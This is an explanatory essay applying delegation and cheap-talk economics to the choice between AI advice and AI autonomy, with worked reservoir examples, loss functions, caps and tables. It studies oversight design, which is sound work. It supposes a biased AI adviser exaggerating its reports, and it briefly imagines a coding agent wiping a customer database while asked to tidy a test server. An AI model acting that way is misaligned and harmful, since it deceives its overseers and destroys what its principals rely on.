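# Irreversible and catastrophic losses in the choice between AI advice and AI autonomy

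## The choice between advice and autonomy, and what makes a loss severe

In economics, delegation means that a principal, the person or organisation whose interests are at stake, hands the right to make a decision to an agent who knows more but whose wishes differ somewhat from the principal's. The principal can instead keep the decision and ask the agent for advice. The agent can now be an AI system. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, notes that some AI systems only advise people or help them write, while others complete tasks largely on their own. When an AI gives advice, it reports what it knows and a human decides, whereas under delegation, or autonomy, it acts without asking first.

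Much of the theory of this choice goes back to two papers about people and firms. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed how much a biased adviser can tell the principal, the person who makes the decision. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared that outcome with letting the adviser decide, and found that the principal often does better by delegating the decision.

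Comparing advice with autonomy requires a loss function, a rule that uses the size and direction of an error to measure how bad it is. The usual choice is quadratic loss, which squares the error. Doubling the error therefore quadruples the loss, and actions that are too high or too low by the same amount are equally bad. Work on AI has also adopted this convention. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a user who can hand a decision to a generative AI system, and scores the result by the squared distance from the user's ideal action.

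### Why a biased adviser can only speak coarsely

Suppose a human operator has to decide how much water to release from a reservoir. The right amount, in millions of cubic metres, lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the situation, which economists call the state. The AI observes the state exactly. The human knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The human wants the release to match the state, while the AI wants it higher by a fixed amount b, called the bias, which both sides know. The AI sends a message, and the human reads it and picks the release. The AI can send any message without penalty and the human cannot check it, so economists call it cheap talk.

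Let b be 0.1, and suppose at first that the human takes every report literally. In state 0.3 the AI would like a release of 0.4, so it reports 0.4 and gets what it wants. But the human knows about the bias and subtracts 0.1 from every report. The AI then does better by adding 0.2 to the state, and because it can answer any such correction by exaggerating more, no code that conveys the exact state is stable.

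Whether a biased AI adviser tells the truth depends on how small a lie it can tell relative to its bias. In *Lecture 4* of his MIT course notes, Wolitzky (2024) gives an example with four possible states: 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. An adviser with a bias of 3/16 has a reason to lie in state 0, because the truth leads to a decision 3/16 away from the one it wants, while claiming 1/4 leads to a decision only 1/16 away. With a small enough bias, the adviser is honest, because even the smallest available lie would overshoot its preferred decision by more than the truth falls short.

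Coarse messages rely on the same effect. Suppose the AI can say only "low" or "high". The human takes "low" to mean anything from 0 to 0.3 and releases the midpoint, 0.15, and takes "high" to mean anything from 0.3 to 1 and releases 0.65. In state 0.2 the AI would like a release of 0.3. "Low" leads to a release 0.15 below that and "high" to one 0.35 above it, so the AI says "low", which is true. In state 0.3 the AI would like 0.4, which is midway between the two releases, so it has no preference. Above 0.3 it prefers "high", which is also true, so the arrangement works without either side having to trust the other's goodwill.

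Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the adviser in every equilibrium reveals only which interval the state lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands. With uniform states and quadratic loss, each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, where b is the adviser's bias. At a bias of 0.1, the difference is 0.4, so two intervals have lengths of 0.3 and 0.7. Three intervals would not fit, because their lengths would add up to more than 1.

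So the human learns least about the upper part of the range, towards which the AI leans. Economists use the term "residual uncertainty" for what the human still does not know after hearing the advice. Here it is large, and after "high" the release can be wrong by as much as 0.35.

Even this much communication is not guaranteed, because there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the human ignores the AI's messages and the AI has no reason to put information in them. Figures for the loss from advice are best cases because they usually assume the most informative equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel argued informally for this assumption, and Wolitzky reports some later formal support. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that delegation carries no comparable risk of miscoordination, because its equilibrium is unique.

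### What each arrangement costs

Under quadratic loss, an interval of length L adds L³/12 to the expected loss. With a bias of 0.1, the expected loss from advice is therefore (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031, and more than nine tenths of that comes from the long upper interval. If the AI sets the release itself, the release is always 0.1 too high and the loss is 0.1², or 0.010. A human who decides with no information releases 0.5 and has an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

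Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, compares advice with delegation for every size of bias b. With n intervals, the loss from advice is 1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3, and the loss from delegation is b². (His preliminary draft misprints the first denominator as 12n, but this does not affect his ranking.)

| Bias | Intervals in the best advice | Cost of advice | Cost of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
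| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Delegation has a lower expected loss than advice whenever advice conveys any information. At a bias of 0.25, the adviser can no longer say anything credible, but delegating is still better than deciding alone, and it remains better until the bias reaches 1/(2√3), about 0.29. As the bias shrinks, the relative gap between advice and delegation grows, because the loss from delegation falls with the square of the bias while the loss from advice falls roughly in proportion to the bias. At a bias of 0.01, the loss from advice is about 33 times as large.

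Dessein shows more generally that a principal prefers to delegate to a better-informed agent as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty about the environment. According to Ottaviani, this requires the loss to be convex (each further step of error adds at least as much loss as the last) and symmetric, and the bias to be small enough. Delegation uses all the agent's information but biases the decision toward what the agent prefers, while advice avoids that bias but leaves the principal to decide without some of the information. Delegation does so well because even a small bias destroys a surprising amount of information when the agent only gives advice.

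The human cannot get the benefits of both options by keeping the decision and promising to follow the AI's recommendation, because the human would not keep the promise. On hearing that the AI wants 0.4, the human would infer that the state is 0.3 and release 0.3, and an AI that expects this stops being precise. According to *Optimally Biased Expertise*, any misalignment in the uniform-quadratic setting makes the principal willing to override the recommendation. Delegation works as a commitment because the human gives up the power to correct the AI, and the AI's information can be used in full only once the human has done so.

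Some arrangements fall between advice and full autonomy. A cap lets the AI choose freely up to a limit, which slightly reduces the loss from delegation. Arve and Honryo (2015), in *Delegation and Communication*, give 1 − b as the best cap in the uniform-quadratic case. In Dessein's analysis, a right of veto typically lowers the principal's expected payoff unless the conflict is extreme.

Some of the assumptions favour delegation, namely that the AI has perfect information, the human has none, and the bias is constant and known. The last is perhaps the hardest to accept for present AI systems. *Friend or Foe* (2025) drops it and considers a designer who faces an AI that may be aligned or misaligned, where both types can send cheap-talk messages. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), the principal is also uncertain about the agent. The paper proves that when their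 values differ, the principal is willing to delegate every possible decision only if alignment is nearly perfect. But when an agent's greater reach changes which problems it faces, delegating to a capable, misaligned agent can have a higher expected value than delegating to a perfectly aligned one with limited reach. This is another form of Dessein's trade-off, and it also depends on how the principal counts losses.

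### Five properties of severe losses

The losses in this reservoir example are small. Delegation makes the release 0.1 too high every time, and the largest error advice can produce is 0.35, a squared loss of about 0.12. The worry about autonomous AI concerns a different kind of loss. Terms such as "catastrophic" and "tail risk" cover at least five different things, which enter the model at different points and can each occur without the others.

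A loss is steep when it grows faster than the square of the error. If it grows with the fourth power, for example, doubling the error multiplies the loss by sixteen. A ship in a narrow channel faces a similar loss. Drifting a few metres off the centre line does almost no harm, but drifting fifty metres puts the ship on the rocks. If the rocks are equally close on both sides, the loss is steep but not lopsided.

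A loss is lopsided when an error in one direction does more harm than an equal error in the other. An aircraft with a tonne too much fuel burns a little extra, but one with a tonne too little may not reach the runway. Lopsided losses need not be steep. If a baker loses 1 on every unsold loaf and 3 on every loaf the shop runs short, the loss rises in a straight line on both sides, and for large errors it rises more slowly than any loss proportional to the square of the error.

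A heavy tail is a property of the situations a decision-maker faces. A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are more likely than in a thin-tailed distribution of equal variance. Most wildfires, for example, burn a small area, but a few burn more than all the rest together. Deimen and Szalay (2024), in *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe*, study advice and delegation when states can be arbitrarily extreme. They find that stretching all states by the same factor lowers the payoff of both arrangements without changing which is better, and they contrast this with convex transformations, which stretch some parts of the range more than others. So more risk, in the ordinary sense of more variance, is not the same as a heavier tail. A heavy tail also doesn't imply mistakes, since a fire service that foresees every fire and sends the right number of crews makes no errors even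 in an extreme season.

Rare catastrophic AI error concerns the pattern of the AI's own mistakes. The AI at the reservoir is wrong by the same modest amount each time, but a real system might do a job correctly 999 times and go badly wrong on the thousandth, in routine circumstances. For example, a company might ask a coding agent to tidy up a test server, and the agent might wipe the customer database instead. No extreme outside event caused this, so the error is catastrophic even though the situation is not heavy-tailed. The error is also reversible if the company can restore the data from a backup at an expense that is high but worth paying.

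An action is irreversible if its effects can't be undone, or if undoing them would take more resources than it is worth. Deleting the only copy of an archive is irreversible. So is shredding a shopping list, though that loss is trivial. Unlike the other four properties, irreversibility only has meaning over time. The Crawford-Sobel game has a single decision and no later period, so it can't represent the difference between a release that the operator could reverse the next morning and one that nobody could ever reverse.

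### One irreversible action

A single yes-or-no choice can challenge the theory. An irreversible action gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 with probability 0.05, while doing nothing yields zero. The expected value of acting is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. The 5% was chosen for easy arithmetic and is not an estimate of how often any AI system fails.

The action is irreversible, and its possible loss is ten times its possible gain. If the 5% chance of loss comes from the AI's misjudgement, it is also a case of rare catastrophic error. There is no heavy tail because there are only two outcomes, and steepness does not apply because errors do not vary in size. A principal who cares only about expected value and can learn nothing more takes the action. For that principal, it makes no difference whether the AI recommends the action and a human agrees or the AI acts on its own.

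The yes-or-no form also removes part of the problem with advice in the reservoir case. There the human could always release slightly less water than the AI preferred, and because the AI anticipated this, the exchange of information was ruined. With only two options, the human can't make such small adjustments. *Optimally Biased Expertise* describes a setting without the continuum of states and actions, where the misalignment is too small to give the principal any reason to override the recommendation. In such a case the argument about lost information is weaker, and the size and permanence of the possible loss matter more.

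Dessein's comparison does not settle whether a small bias still makes autonomy the better arrangement when one action in twenty loses ten times what a good one earns and nobody can undo it, or whether the human should keep the decision and put up with knowing less. An earlier version of the paper, Dessein (2000), noted that the benefits of delegation vary with the principal's risk aversion and the uncertainty of the environment. The conditions that Ottaviani reports cover losses that are convex and symmetric. A steep loss can meet them if the bias is small enough, though how small may depend on how steep the loss is. A lopsided loss does not meet them because it is not symmetric. An AI that is nearly always right and occasionally disastrous also has no constant bias to measure, and an irreversible action has future consequences that the model leaves out.

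## When large errors cost disproportionately more

Suppose releasing too much water is as bad as releasing too little, and the loss grows faster than the square of the error. When the AI's bias is small and known, this steeper loss favours delegation, even though large mistakes are what people fear from an autonomous machine. An AI that sets the release itself is off by the same modest amount in every state. A human who acts on coarse advice is sometimes almost exactly right but sometimes far off, and a steep loss weights those large errors heavily.

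### The reservoir with a fourth-power loss

If the human and the AI both measure loss by the fourth power of the error and the bias stays at 0.1, the best advice still divides the range into intervals of length 0.3 and 0.7. The AI is still indifferent between the two messages at the boundary, because equal distances are equally bad under any symmetric loss. The human still chooses the midpoint of each interval, because that balances the errors on either side. The steeper loss therefore changes only the loss from each error, not the messages, the releases or the errors themselves.

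If loss is the fourth power of the error, the expected loss under delegation is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. Under advice, an interval of length L adds L⁵/80 to the expected loss, so the total is (0.00243 + 0.16807)/80, or about 0.0021. This is about 21 times the loss under delegation, compared with about 3 times under quadratic loss. The largest error is 0.10 under delegation and 0.35 under advice.

The same calculation works for other powers. The last column gives the largest bias at which delegating is still better than deciding without advice.

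| Power of the error | Cost of advice | Cost of delegation | Ratio | Largest bias at which delegating beats deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 | 3.1 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 0.0001 | 21 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.00018 | 0.000001 | 184 | 0.36 |

The costs can be meaningfully compared only within a row. They get smaller further down the table because the errors are fractions, and a fraction shrinks when raised to a higher power.

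Advice brings the release closer to the ideal than delegation does in 40% of states. But in 10% of states, advice leaves an error above 0.3. Those states account for about a third of the total loss from advice when loss grows with the square of the error, and more than half when it grows with the fourth power.

### Losses in general

In the reservoir case, the ranking holds for every symmetric convex loss, not only for powers. The average error size under advice is 0.145, already more than the constant 0.1 under delegation. By Jensen's inequality, varying errors produce an average convex loss at least as large as the loss from a constant error of the same average size. The average loss under advice is therefore at least as large as the loss from a constant error of 0.145.

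The argument extends to every bias b. With n intervals, the average error under advice is 1/(4n) + b²n(n² − 1)/3, which is greater than b for any feasible division into two or more intervals. So with uniform states, delegation beats informative advice however steep the loss is.

Dessein's result for small biases also holds for distributions more general than the uniform, as Ottaviani notes. A steeper loss function makes delegation's advantage at small biases much larger. In the reservoir case, at a bias of 0.01, the loss from advice is about 33 times the loss from delegation when the loss function is quadratic, and about 2,600 times when it is fourth-power.

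The condition on the bias matters when the states are not uniformly distributed. Deimen and Szalay cite work by Chen and Gordon, who used Beta distributions, a flexible family on a bounded range, and found combinations of bias and variance under which informative advice is better than delegation. This fits Dessein's requirement that the conflict be small relative to the principal's uncertainty. A human who is already fairly sure of the state gains less from the AI's extra knowledge but still loses from its bias.

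### When someone can design the advice

Advice does badly in the reservoir case partly because the AI sees the state perfectly and nobody can change what it sees. In *Information and Communication in Organizations*, Deimen and Szalay let a third party, such as a firm's headquarters, decide how precisely an adviser observes both the decision-maker's ideal action and the adviser's own. The two ideal actions are positively correlated and equal on average, so the adviser has no constant bias in one direction.

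The result requires a symmetric loss function at least as convex as quadratic loss. Convexity here means the size of the error times the loss function's second derivative, divided by its first derivative. This measure is 1 for quadratic loss and 3 for fourth-power loss.

If everyone could see the adviser's conclusion, headquarters would be indifferent among many designs under quadratic loss, because any gain in one side's precision would reduce the other's by the same amount. Under a steeper loss, leaving one side with a lot of uncertainty raises that side's loss by more than it lowers the other's, so there is a single best design, which leaves both sides equally uncertain.

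The adviser's conclusion is private, but under this design the adviser has no reason to distort it. The decision-maker follows the advice, and everyone does as well as if the adviser had the right to decide. Delegation with limits could not improve on this result either. This equality between advice and delegation depends on the design, and Deimen and Szalay note that it fails when the adviser's information is simply given, as it is in the reservoir case.

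*Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (2019) models an expert who chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision gathers information that suits their own interests, but one who can only advise knows that the decision-maker will discount self-serving advice. In some problems, the adviser therefore gathers information that is equally useful to both, which makes advice better than delegation.

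Another way to improve advice is to pass it through an intermediary. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official's filtering makes it easier for the junior to be truthful. For some degrees of misalignment, delegation does strictly worse than this mediated advice, even though it does better than direct advice in Dessein's comparison.

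These arrangements weaken the case for delegation, although the calculation behind it still holds. A steep loss function penalizes advice for its largest errors, so making the advice more precise where it was least precise removes much of the penalty.

### One rule or a menu of rules

A human who does not know how biased an AI is could impose one limit on every AI, or offer a menu of rules and learn something about the AI's bias from its choice. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, shows that the better option depends on how steeply the loss rises with the size of the error. In his model, the agent knows its own bias, picks a rule from the menu, then observes the state and acts within the rule. The state is uniformly distributed, the bias is independent of the state, and the principal's and agent's losses are calculated by raising their errors to the same power.

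If the power is 2 or more, the best rule is a single cap for everyone, regardless of how many biases are possible or how likely each one is. If the power is below 2 and every possible bias is under one half, the principal does better with a menu of rules, some of which allow low and high actions but forbid those in between.

Tanner's example with absolute loss (a power of 1) shows how a gap can help. The bias is either 0.1 or 0.4, with equal probability. The best single cap is 0.75. (Tanner gives 0.7, but minimizing the expected loss yields 0.75, and his argument works with either.) The human can improve on this cap by offering two rules:

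- releases up to 0.4, or between 0.6 and 0.75
- releases between 0.4 and 0.74

The mildly biased AI chooses the first rule because it often wants a low release. The strongly biased AI never wants a release below 0.4, so it loses nothing at the low end of the second rule. It would also rather accept a slightly lower maximum than the gap. The human gains because the strongly biased AI now has a lower maximum.

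The gap itself does not raise the human's average loss under absolute loss. Without the gap, the mildly biased AI would be 0.1 too high in all states between 0.3 and 0.5. With it, the AI must release either 0.4 or 0.6, so its error ranges from 0 to 0.2 but still averages 0.1. In those states, the gap raises the average quadratic loss from 0.01 to about 0.013 and more than triples the average fourth-power loss, from 0.0001 to 0.00032.

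Advice leads to high losses for the same reason. When the AI can say only "low" or "high", the releases are the same as if the human had let it choose only 0.15 or 0.65, which amounts to a rule with a very wide gap.

The dividing line is a power of 2 because a gap is useful only as a deterrent. It has to hurt the strongly biased AI enough to make it choose the other rule, without hurting the human too much. Under quadratic loss the two harms are equal. Under steeper losses the gap hurts the human more than the AI, so the human does better to fill it and stop sorting the AIs by their choices. The result also assumes that there are no payments. Tanner shows that when the principal can attach payments to the rules, a single rule is often no longer best, even under quadratic loss.

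How steeply losses rise with the size of an error also affects the best cap when the human is unsure of the AI's bias. If the human knows the bias b, and it is below one half, the best cap is 1 − b whatever the power of the loss function. If the bias could be either 0.1 or 0.4, the best single cap falls from 0.75 under absolute loss to 0.71 under quadratic loss and 0.66 under fourth-power loss. As the power rises further, the cap approaches 0.6, the best cap for an AI with a bias of 0.4. A human who is unsure about the AI and fears large errors should therefore set the cap with the most biased plausible AI in mind, even though this gives somewhat worse results if the AI is less biased.

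### What the argument needs

The case for delegating to an AI under steep losses depends on a known bias, an AI that actually observes the state, and bounded errors.

Uncertainty about the AI's bias can make unlimited delegation worse than deciding alone. Suppose the bias is 0.1 with probability 0.9 and 0.6 with probability 0.1. Under quadratic loss, the expected loss is 0.045 from delegating and 0.083 from deciding alone. Under fourth-power loss, delegating is slightly worse, with an expected loss of 0.0131 compared with 0.0125, because almost all of its expected loss comes from the case where the bias is 0.6.

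Capping releases at 0.66 restores delegation's advantage, with a loss of only about 0.0033. A well-chosen cap can't do worse than advice here either, because the human could get any outcome of advice by restricting the AI to a set of permitted releases, and Tanner shows that a cap is the best such set when the power is 2 or more. The human still needs a reasonable idea of how likely each bias is, since an operator who never considered a bias of 0.6 would set the limit too high.

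If the AI observes the state imprecisely, delegation's advantage shrinks but does not necessarily reverse. Suppose the AI's estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. This noise affects both arrangements, because the human can learn no more from the AI than the AI knows. Under fourth-power loss, the average loss is then 0.0008 with delegation and about 0.0041 with advice, so advice is about 5 times worse, down from 21 times without the noise. The ranking reverses if the AI knows no more than the human. The AI would then always release 0.6, for an average loss of 0.0176, while the human would release 0.5, for an average loss of 0.0125.

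Large errors by the AI weaken the argument for delegation the most. Suppose an autonomous AI with a bias of 0.1 occasionally misses by 1, and a human who kept the decision would have refused the action. Under quadratic loss, one such error adds as much loss as 100 routine errors of 0.1, and one in about 48 actions would cancel the advantage of delegation over advice. Under fourth-power loss, it adds as much loss as 10,000 routine errors, and one in about 490 actions is enough. If the AI's errors have no upper limit, even rarer failures can outweigh everything delegation gains from using the AI's information.

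## When errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other

Suppose that releasing too much water from a dam floods the farms below, while releasing too little only leaves the reservoir fuller than it should be. A symmetric loss function, however steep, treats errors of the same size as equally bad in both directions. If one direction is worse, the decision to delegate depends on the direction of the AI's bias as well as its size. An AI biased toward the less harmful error may be safe to leave in charge, even though an equal bias in the other direction would make it unsafe.

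### Linex loss

A common model of lopsided losses is the linex function, which combines a linear and an exponential term. If e is the overshoot (the action minus the ideal action) and k sets the degree of asymmetry, the loss is exp(ke) − ke − 1. A perfect decision has zero loss. When k is positive, the loss rises almost exponentially for overshoots and almost in a straight line for undershoots. A negative k reverses the two. With k = 10, the asymmetry is mild for small errors and severe for large ones:

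| Size of error | Loss if too high | Loss if too low | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 4.39 | 1.14 | 3.9 |
| 0.30 | 16.1 | 2.05 | 7.8 |

Varian introduced the function in 1975 to assess real estate values. Dixit, Holan and Wikle (2024), in *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data*, explain that a seller who asks too little sells quickly and loses some money, while one who asks too much may not sell at all. They describe a similar asymmetry for floods and epidemics, where mitigation often costs much less than the damage it prevents.

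*Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts* (Zellner, 1986) shows that linex loss is close to k²e²/2 for a small error e. The quadratic model is therefore a fair approximation as long as nobody makes a large mistake.

### Aiming low on purpose

Suppose that the human, after hearing the AI's advice and checking the gauges, believes that the ideal release is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. Here s measures residual uncertainty. If the human releases y, the expected loss is exp(k(y − m) + k²s²/2) − k(y − m) − 1. Setting the derivative to zero makes the exponential term equal to 1, so the best release is

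y = m − ks²/2.

The human should therefore aim below the best estimate, by a margin that grows with both the asymmetry and the uncertainty. With this release, the expected loss is k²s²/2, the same as the quadratic approximation gives for an unbiased guess, so the safety margin fully offsets the effect of the asymmetry.

An AI that sees the state exactly and always overshoots by b has a loss of exp(kb) − kb − 1. The AI should act alone only if

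exp(kb) − kb − 1 < k²s²/2.

As an invented example, let k = 10 and s = 0.1. The human aims 0.05 below the best estimate and has an expected loss of 0.50, compared with 0.65 for releasing the best estimate itself. An AI with a bias of +0.1 has a loss of 0.72, so the human should keep the decision, but an AI with a bias of −0.1 has a loss of 0.37, so the human should delegate to it. Under quadratic loss, the human and both AIs would each have a loss of 0.01, and the choice would be a tie.

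The range of acceptable biases becomes more lopsided as the human's uncertainty grows. With k still at 10:

| Human's residual uncertainty (s) | Human's safety margin | Human's expected loss | Biases at which the AI should act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.13 | −0.05 to +0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.12 to +0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.00 | −0.29 to +0.15 |

Under quadratic loss, each range would run from −s to +s. Knowing less is still a reason for the human to delegate, but it justifies accepting only a little more bias toward flooding, compared with a lot more toward caution.

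The condition changes slightly if the AI also sees the state imperfectly. Suppose its estimate has a normal error with standard deviation r, and it leaves the right safety margin for that error before adding its bias. The right-hand side then becomes k²(s² − r²)/2, so the acceptable bias depends on how much more the AI knows than the human. With r = 0.05 and s = 0.1, the largest acceptable upward bias falls from 0.086 to 0.076.

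An AI can also be biased toward releasing too much water without having a preference for larger releases. If its developers trained it to minimize squared error, it will aim at its best estimate with no safety margin, and release kr²/2 more than the human would with the same information. A symmetric training objective therefore biases an uncertain AI toward the more harmful error whenever the principal's losses are asymmetric.

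### Reading a record of errors

A human who leaves a safety margin will look biased to anyone who averages their past errors. Economists had treated biased forecasts as evidence that forecasters were irrational, and Zellner wrote his paper to correct this mistake. Under linex loss, which penalizes errors in one direction more heavily than errors in the other, the forecast that minimizes expected loss is biased.

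Zellner also shows how to estimate the asymmetry from a record of such forecasts. The estimate is the average error multiplied by −2 and divided by the variance. An operator whose releases average 0.05 too low, with a variance of 0.01, is acting as if k were 10. But this estimate assumes that the operator is behaving optimally. Zellner cites a study in which almost all forecasters underestimated inflation, and notes that past errors alone can't show whether they were irrational, faced an unusual run of years, or were deliberately forecasting low.

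The right margin also changes with conditions. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (1997) finds that the best amount of bias generally varies over time, partly because volatility also varies. In the reservoir example, doubling the standard deviation quadruples the margin, from 0.05 to 0.20. A fixed margin that suits ordinary weather would be much too small in a storm season.

All of this depends on k, which is hard to choose. Dixit and colleagues describe several methods, including asking experts and choosing k so that the decision falls at a stated percentile of the possible outcomes. The percentile may be easier for an operator to discuss. With k = 10 and s = 0.1, the human releases an amount that has a 31% chance of being too high. Someone who finds 31% alarming would want a larger k. Dixit and colleagues reject picking the k that gives the lowest expected loss, because k is supposed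 to describe how harmful errors are, and a lower calculated loss does not reduce the damage from a flood.

### When the AI's bias also limits its advice

The illustration above held the human's uncertainty fixed at 0.1, regardless of the AI's bias. In the reservoir case with uniform states, the human learns about the state only through cheap talk, so the bias also determines how uncertain the human remains.

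Suppose the human and the AI both have linex losses with k = 10, and the AI's bias is +0.1. The AI can still say only "low" or "high", but the boundary between them falls from 0.30 to about 0.15. The human fears overshooting, so "high" now leads to a release of only 0.36, down from 0.65. The AI therefore says "high" in many more states, which makes the message less informative. With a bias of −0.1, the boundary is at about 0.78.

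| | Bias +0.1 | Bias −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without advice | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| Deciding with the best advice | 1.82 | 1.49 |
| Delegation | 0.72 | 0.37 |

Delegation has a lower loss than advice in both directions, by a factor of 2.5 when the AI leans toward flooding and 4.1 when it leans toward caution. Under quadratic loss, the factor was 3.1 in either direction.

A much larger asymmetry reverses the ranking. With a bias of +0.1, no informative advice is possible once k exceeds about 17.5, because the AI would then always say "high". Delegation remains better than deciding without advice until k reaches about 26, where an overshoot of 0.1 causes about six times the loss of an equal undershoot. With a bias of −0.1, delegation is better than deciding without advice at every value of k. Unequal losses are therefore a reason to keep a human in charge when the AI leans toward the more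 harmful error and either the human already knows a lot or the asymmetry is extreme.

### Caps on what the AI may do

A human who worries about overshooting can delegate the decision but forbid large releases. The theory of such limits began with Holmström in 1977. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024), he proved that the best rule is interval delegation, in which the agent may choose anything within a single range, when states are uniformly distributed, losses are quadratic and the bias is constant. If the agent always wants more than the principal does, the range needs only a cap.

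Researchers later studied how far this result extends. Melumad and Shibano (1991) let the bias vary with the state and found that an interval remains best unless the bias is very sensitive to the state, in which case the principal should allow just two actions. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) assumed quadratic losses, derived conditions under which an interval is best, and showed that these conditions hold when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, extended the theory to a broad class of other losses, which makes their results useful here.

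Amador and Bagwell show that the cap must be right on average over the states in which it limits the agent. The cap should therefore equal the release that the human would choose knowing only that the AI would release at least that much without a cap.

With uniform states and a bias of 0.1, a cap of 0.90 stops the AI in states between 0.80 and 1. Under quadratic loss, the human's best release for that range is the midpoint, 0.90, so the cap is correct. Under linex loss with k = 10, the human would release less than the midpoint, so the cap must be lower. Lowering the cap also stops the AI in somewhat lower states, which reduces the human's preferred release further. The cap and the preferred release are equal at about 0.85, where the cap stops the AI in states above 0.75.

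To test whether a more complicated rule could do better, Amador and Bagwell remove a small range of permitted actions from the middle. Agents that would have chosen from the lower part of this gap switch to a lower action, which helps the principal, while those in the upper part switch to a higher one, which harms the principal. The gap also makes the actions more variable. Their conditions ensure that the harm outweighs the benefit. Linex loss fits their framework once each state's losses are rescaled and the probabilities adjusted to match, and the uniform case then meets their conditions. The cap at 0.85 is therefore the best possible set of permitted releases.

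The effect on the cap is small when the bias is small, but it grows quickly:

| Bias | Best cap, quadratic loss | Best cap, overshooting costlier (k = 10) | Best cap, undershooting costlier (k = −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.88 |

When overshooting is worse than undershooting, the cap stops giving the AI any real discretion at a bias of about 0.23. Above that bias, the AI would want to release more than the cap in every state, so the cap amounts to an order to release a fixed amount. The threshold is 0.5 under quadratic loss and about 0.77 when undershooting is worse.

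For a bias of 0.1 and k = 10, adding the cap lowers the expected loss from 0.72 to 0.60. Leaving the cap at 0.90 would give 0.61, so its exact level matters little here. Most of the remaining loss comes from states below the cap, where the AI still overshoots by 0.1. A cap is more valuable when the asymmetry is extreme. At k = 26, full delegation and deciding without advice both have an expected loss of a little under 10, while delegation with a cap of 0.58 has an expected loss of about 6.9. Limited autonomy can therefore be clearly better than ignoring the AI even when unlimited autonomy is not.

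### Where caps work and where they don't

International trade is a large working example. Members of the World Trade Organization negotiate maximum tariffs, and each government may set lower ones. Amador and Bagwell treat a government as an agent that knows how much political pressure it faces from its industries and ignores the harm its tariffs do abroad. Their model gives conditions under which a cap is the best agreement. It also predicts that governments under little pressure will stay below their caps, as many do. The discretion under the caps matters a good deal. Amador and Bagwell cite an estimate that world trade would fall by 9.9% if the major economies raised their tariffs to the permitted maximum.

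A cap may be the wrong kind of limit if high states are much rarer than low ones. In Ball and Gao's framework, an interval can be optimal under a constant bias as long as the density of states falls by a factor of at most about 2.7 over any stretch as long as the bias. A smaller bias makes this requirement easier to meet.

The argument for caps also assumes that the agent already has its information. Ball and Gao consider an agent that has to spend effort to learn the state. If its bias is small, the best rule also forbids the action it would choose without investigating, along with those close to it, so that the agent has more reason to investigate. For example, a dam operator might have an AI that can either run an expensive forecast or simply release the seasonal average. The operator could encourage it to run the forecast by forbidding releases at or near that average. The drawback is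 that the average is sometimes the right release.

*Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) gives conditions for more irregular rules, including short menus of fixed actions and menus that combine fixed actions with a continuous range. These rules are harder to design because the principal has to know more about how the AI's preferences vary with the state.

A human who sets a cap also promises not to interfere below it, and may be tempted to break that promise after seeing what the AI chose. *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) studies a principal who can only partly commit to such promises. Alonso and Matouschek find that when the bias is small, free choice below a threshold is still best for any smooth distribution of states. The human need not promise to stay out of the way above the cap, and can permit higher releases after verifying that the situation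 calls for them.

### Actions that are either taken or not

Many irreversible actions have no size to limit. A company either deletes its old archive or keeps it. Suppose the action gains B if it succeeds and loses C if it fails, while doing nothing yields zero. With a probability p of success, the expected value of acting is pB − (1 − p)C, so a principal who cares about expected value should act only if

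p > C/(B + C).

If the possible loss equals the possible gain, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is 10 times the gain, the threshold is about 91%, and if it is 100 times the gain, about 99%. The earlier example, with a gain of 10, a loss of 100 and a 95% chance of success, exceeds its threshold by only about four percentage points.

*Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) models this choice as one between advice and delegation. An agent receives a signal about whether a project is good and can recommend accepting or rejecting it. The agent loses as much as the principal from a bad project but gains more from a good one, so it recommends some projects that the principal would reject given the same signal.

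When the principal has no information of their own and the advice is informative, advice and delegation lead to the same decisions. The principal can only say yes or no, so they can't make the small corrections that spoil advice in the reservoir case. The recommendation is worth following as long as the projects the agent recommends are good enough on average.

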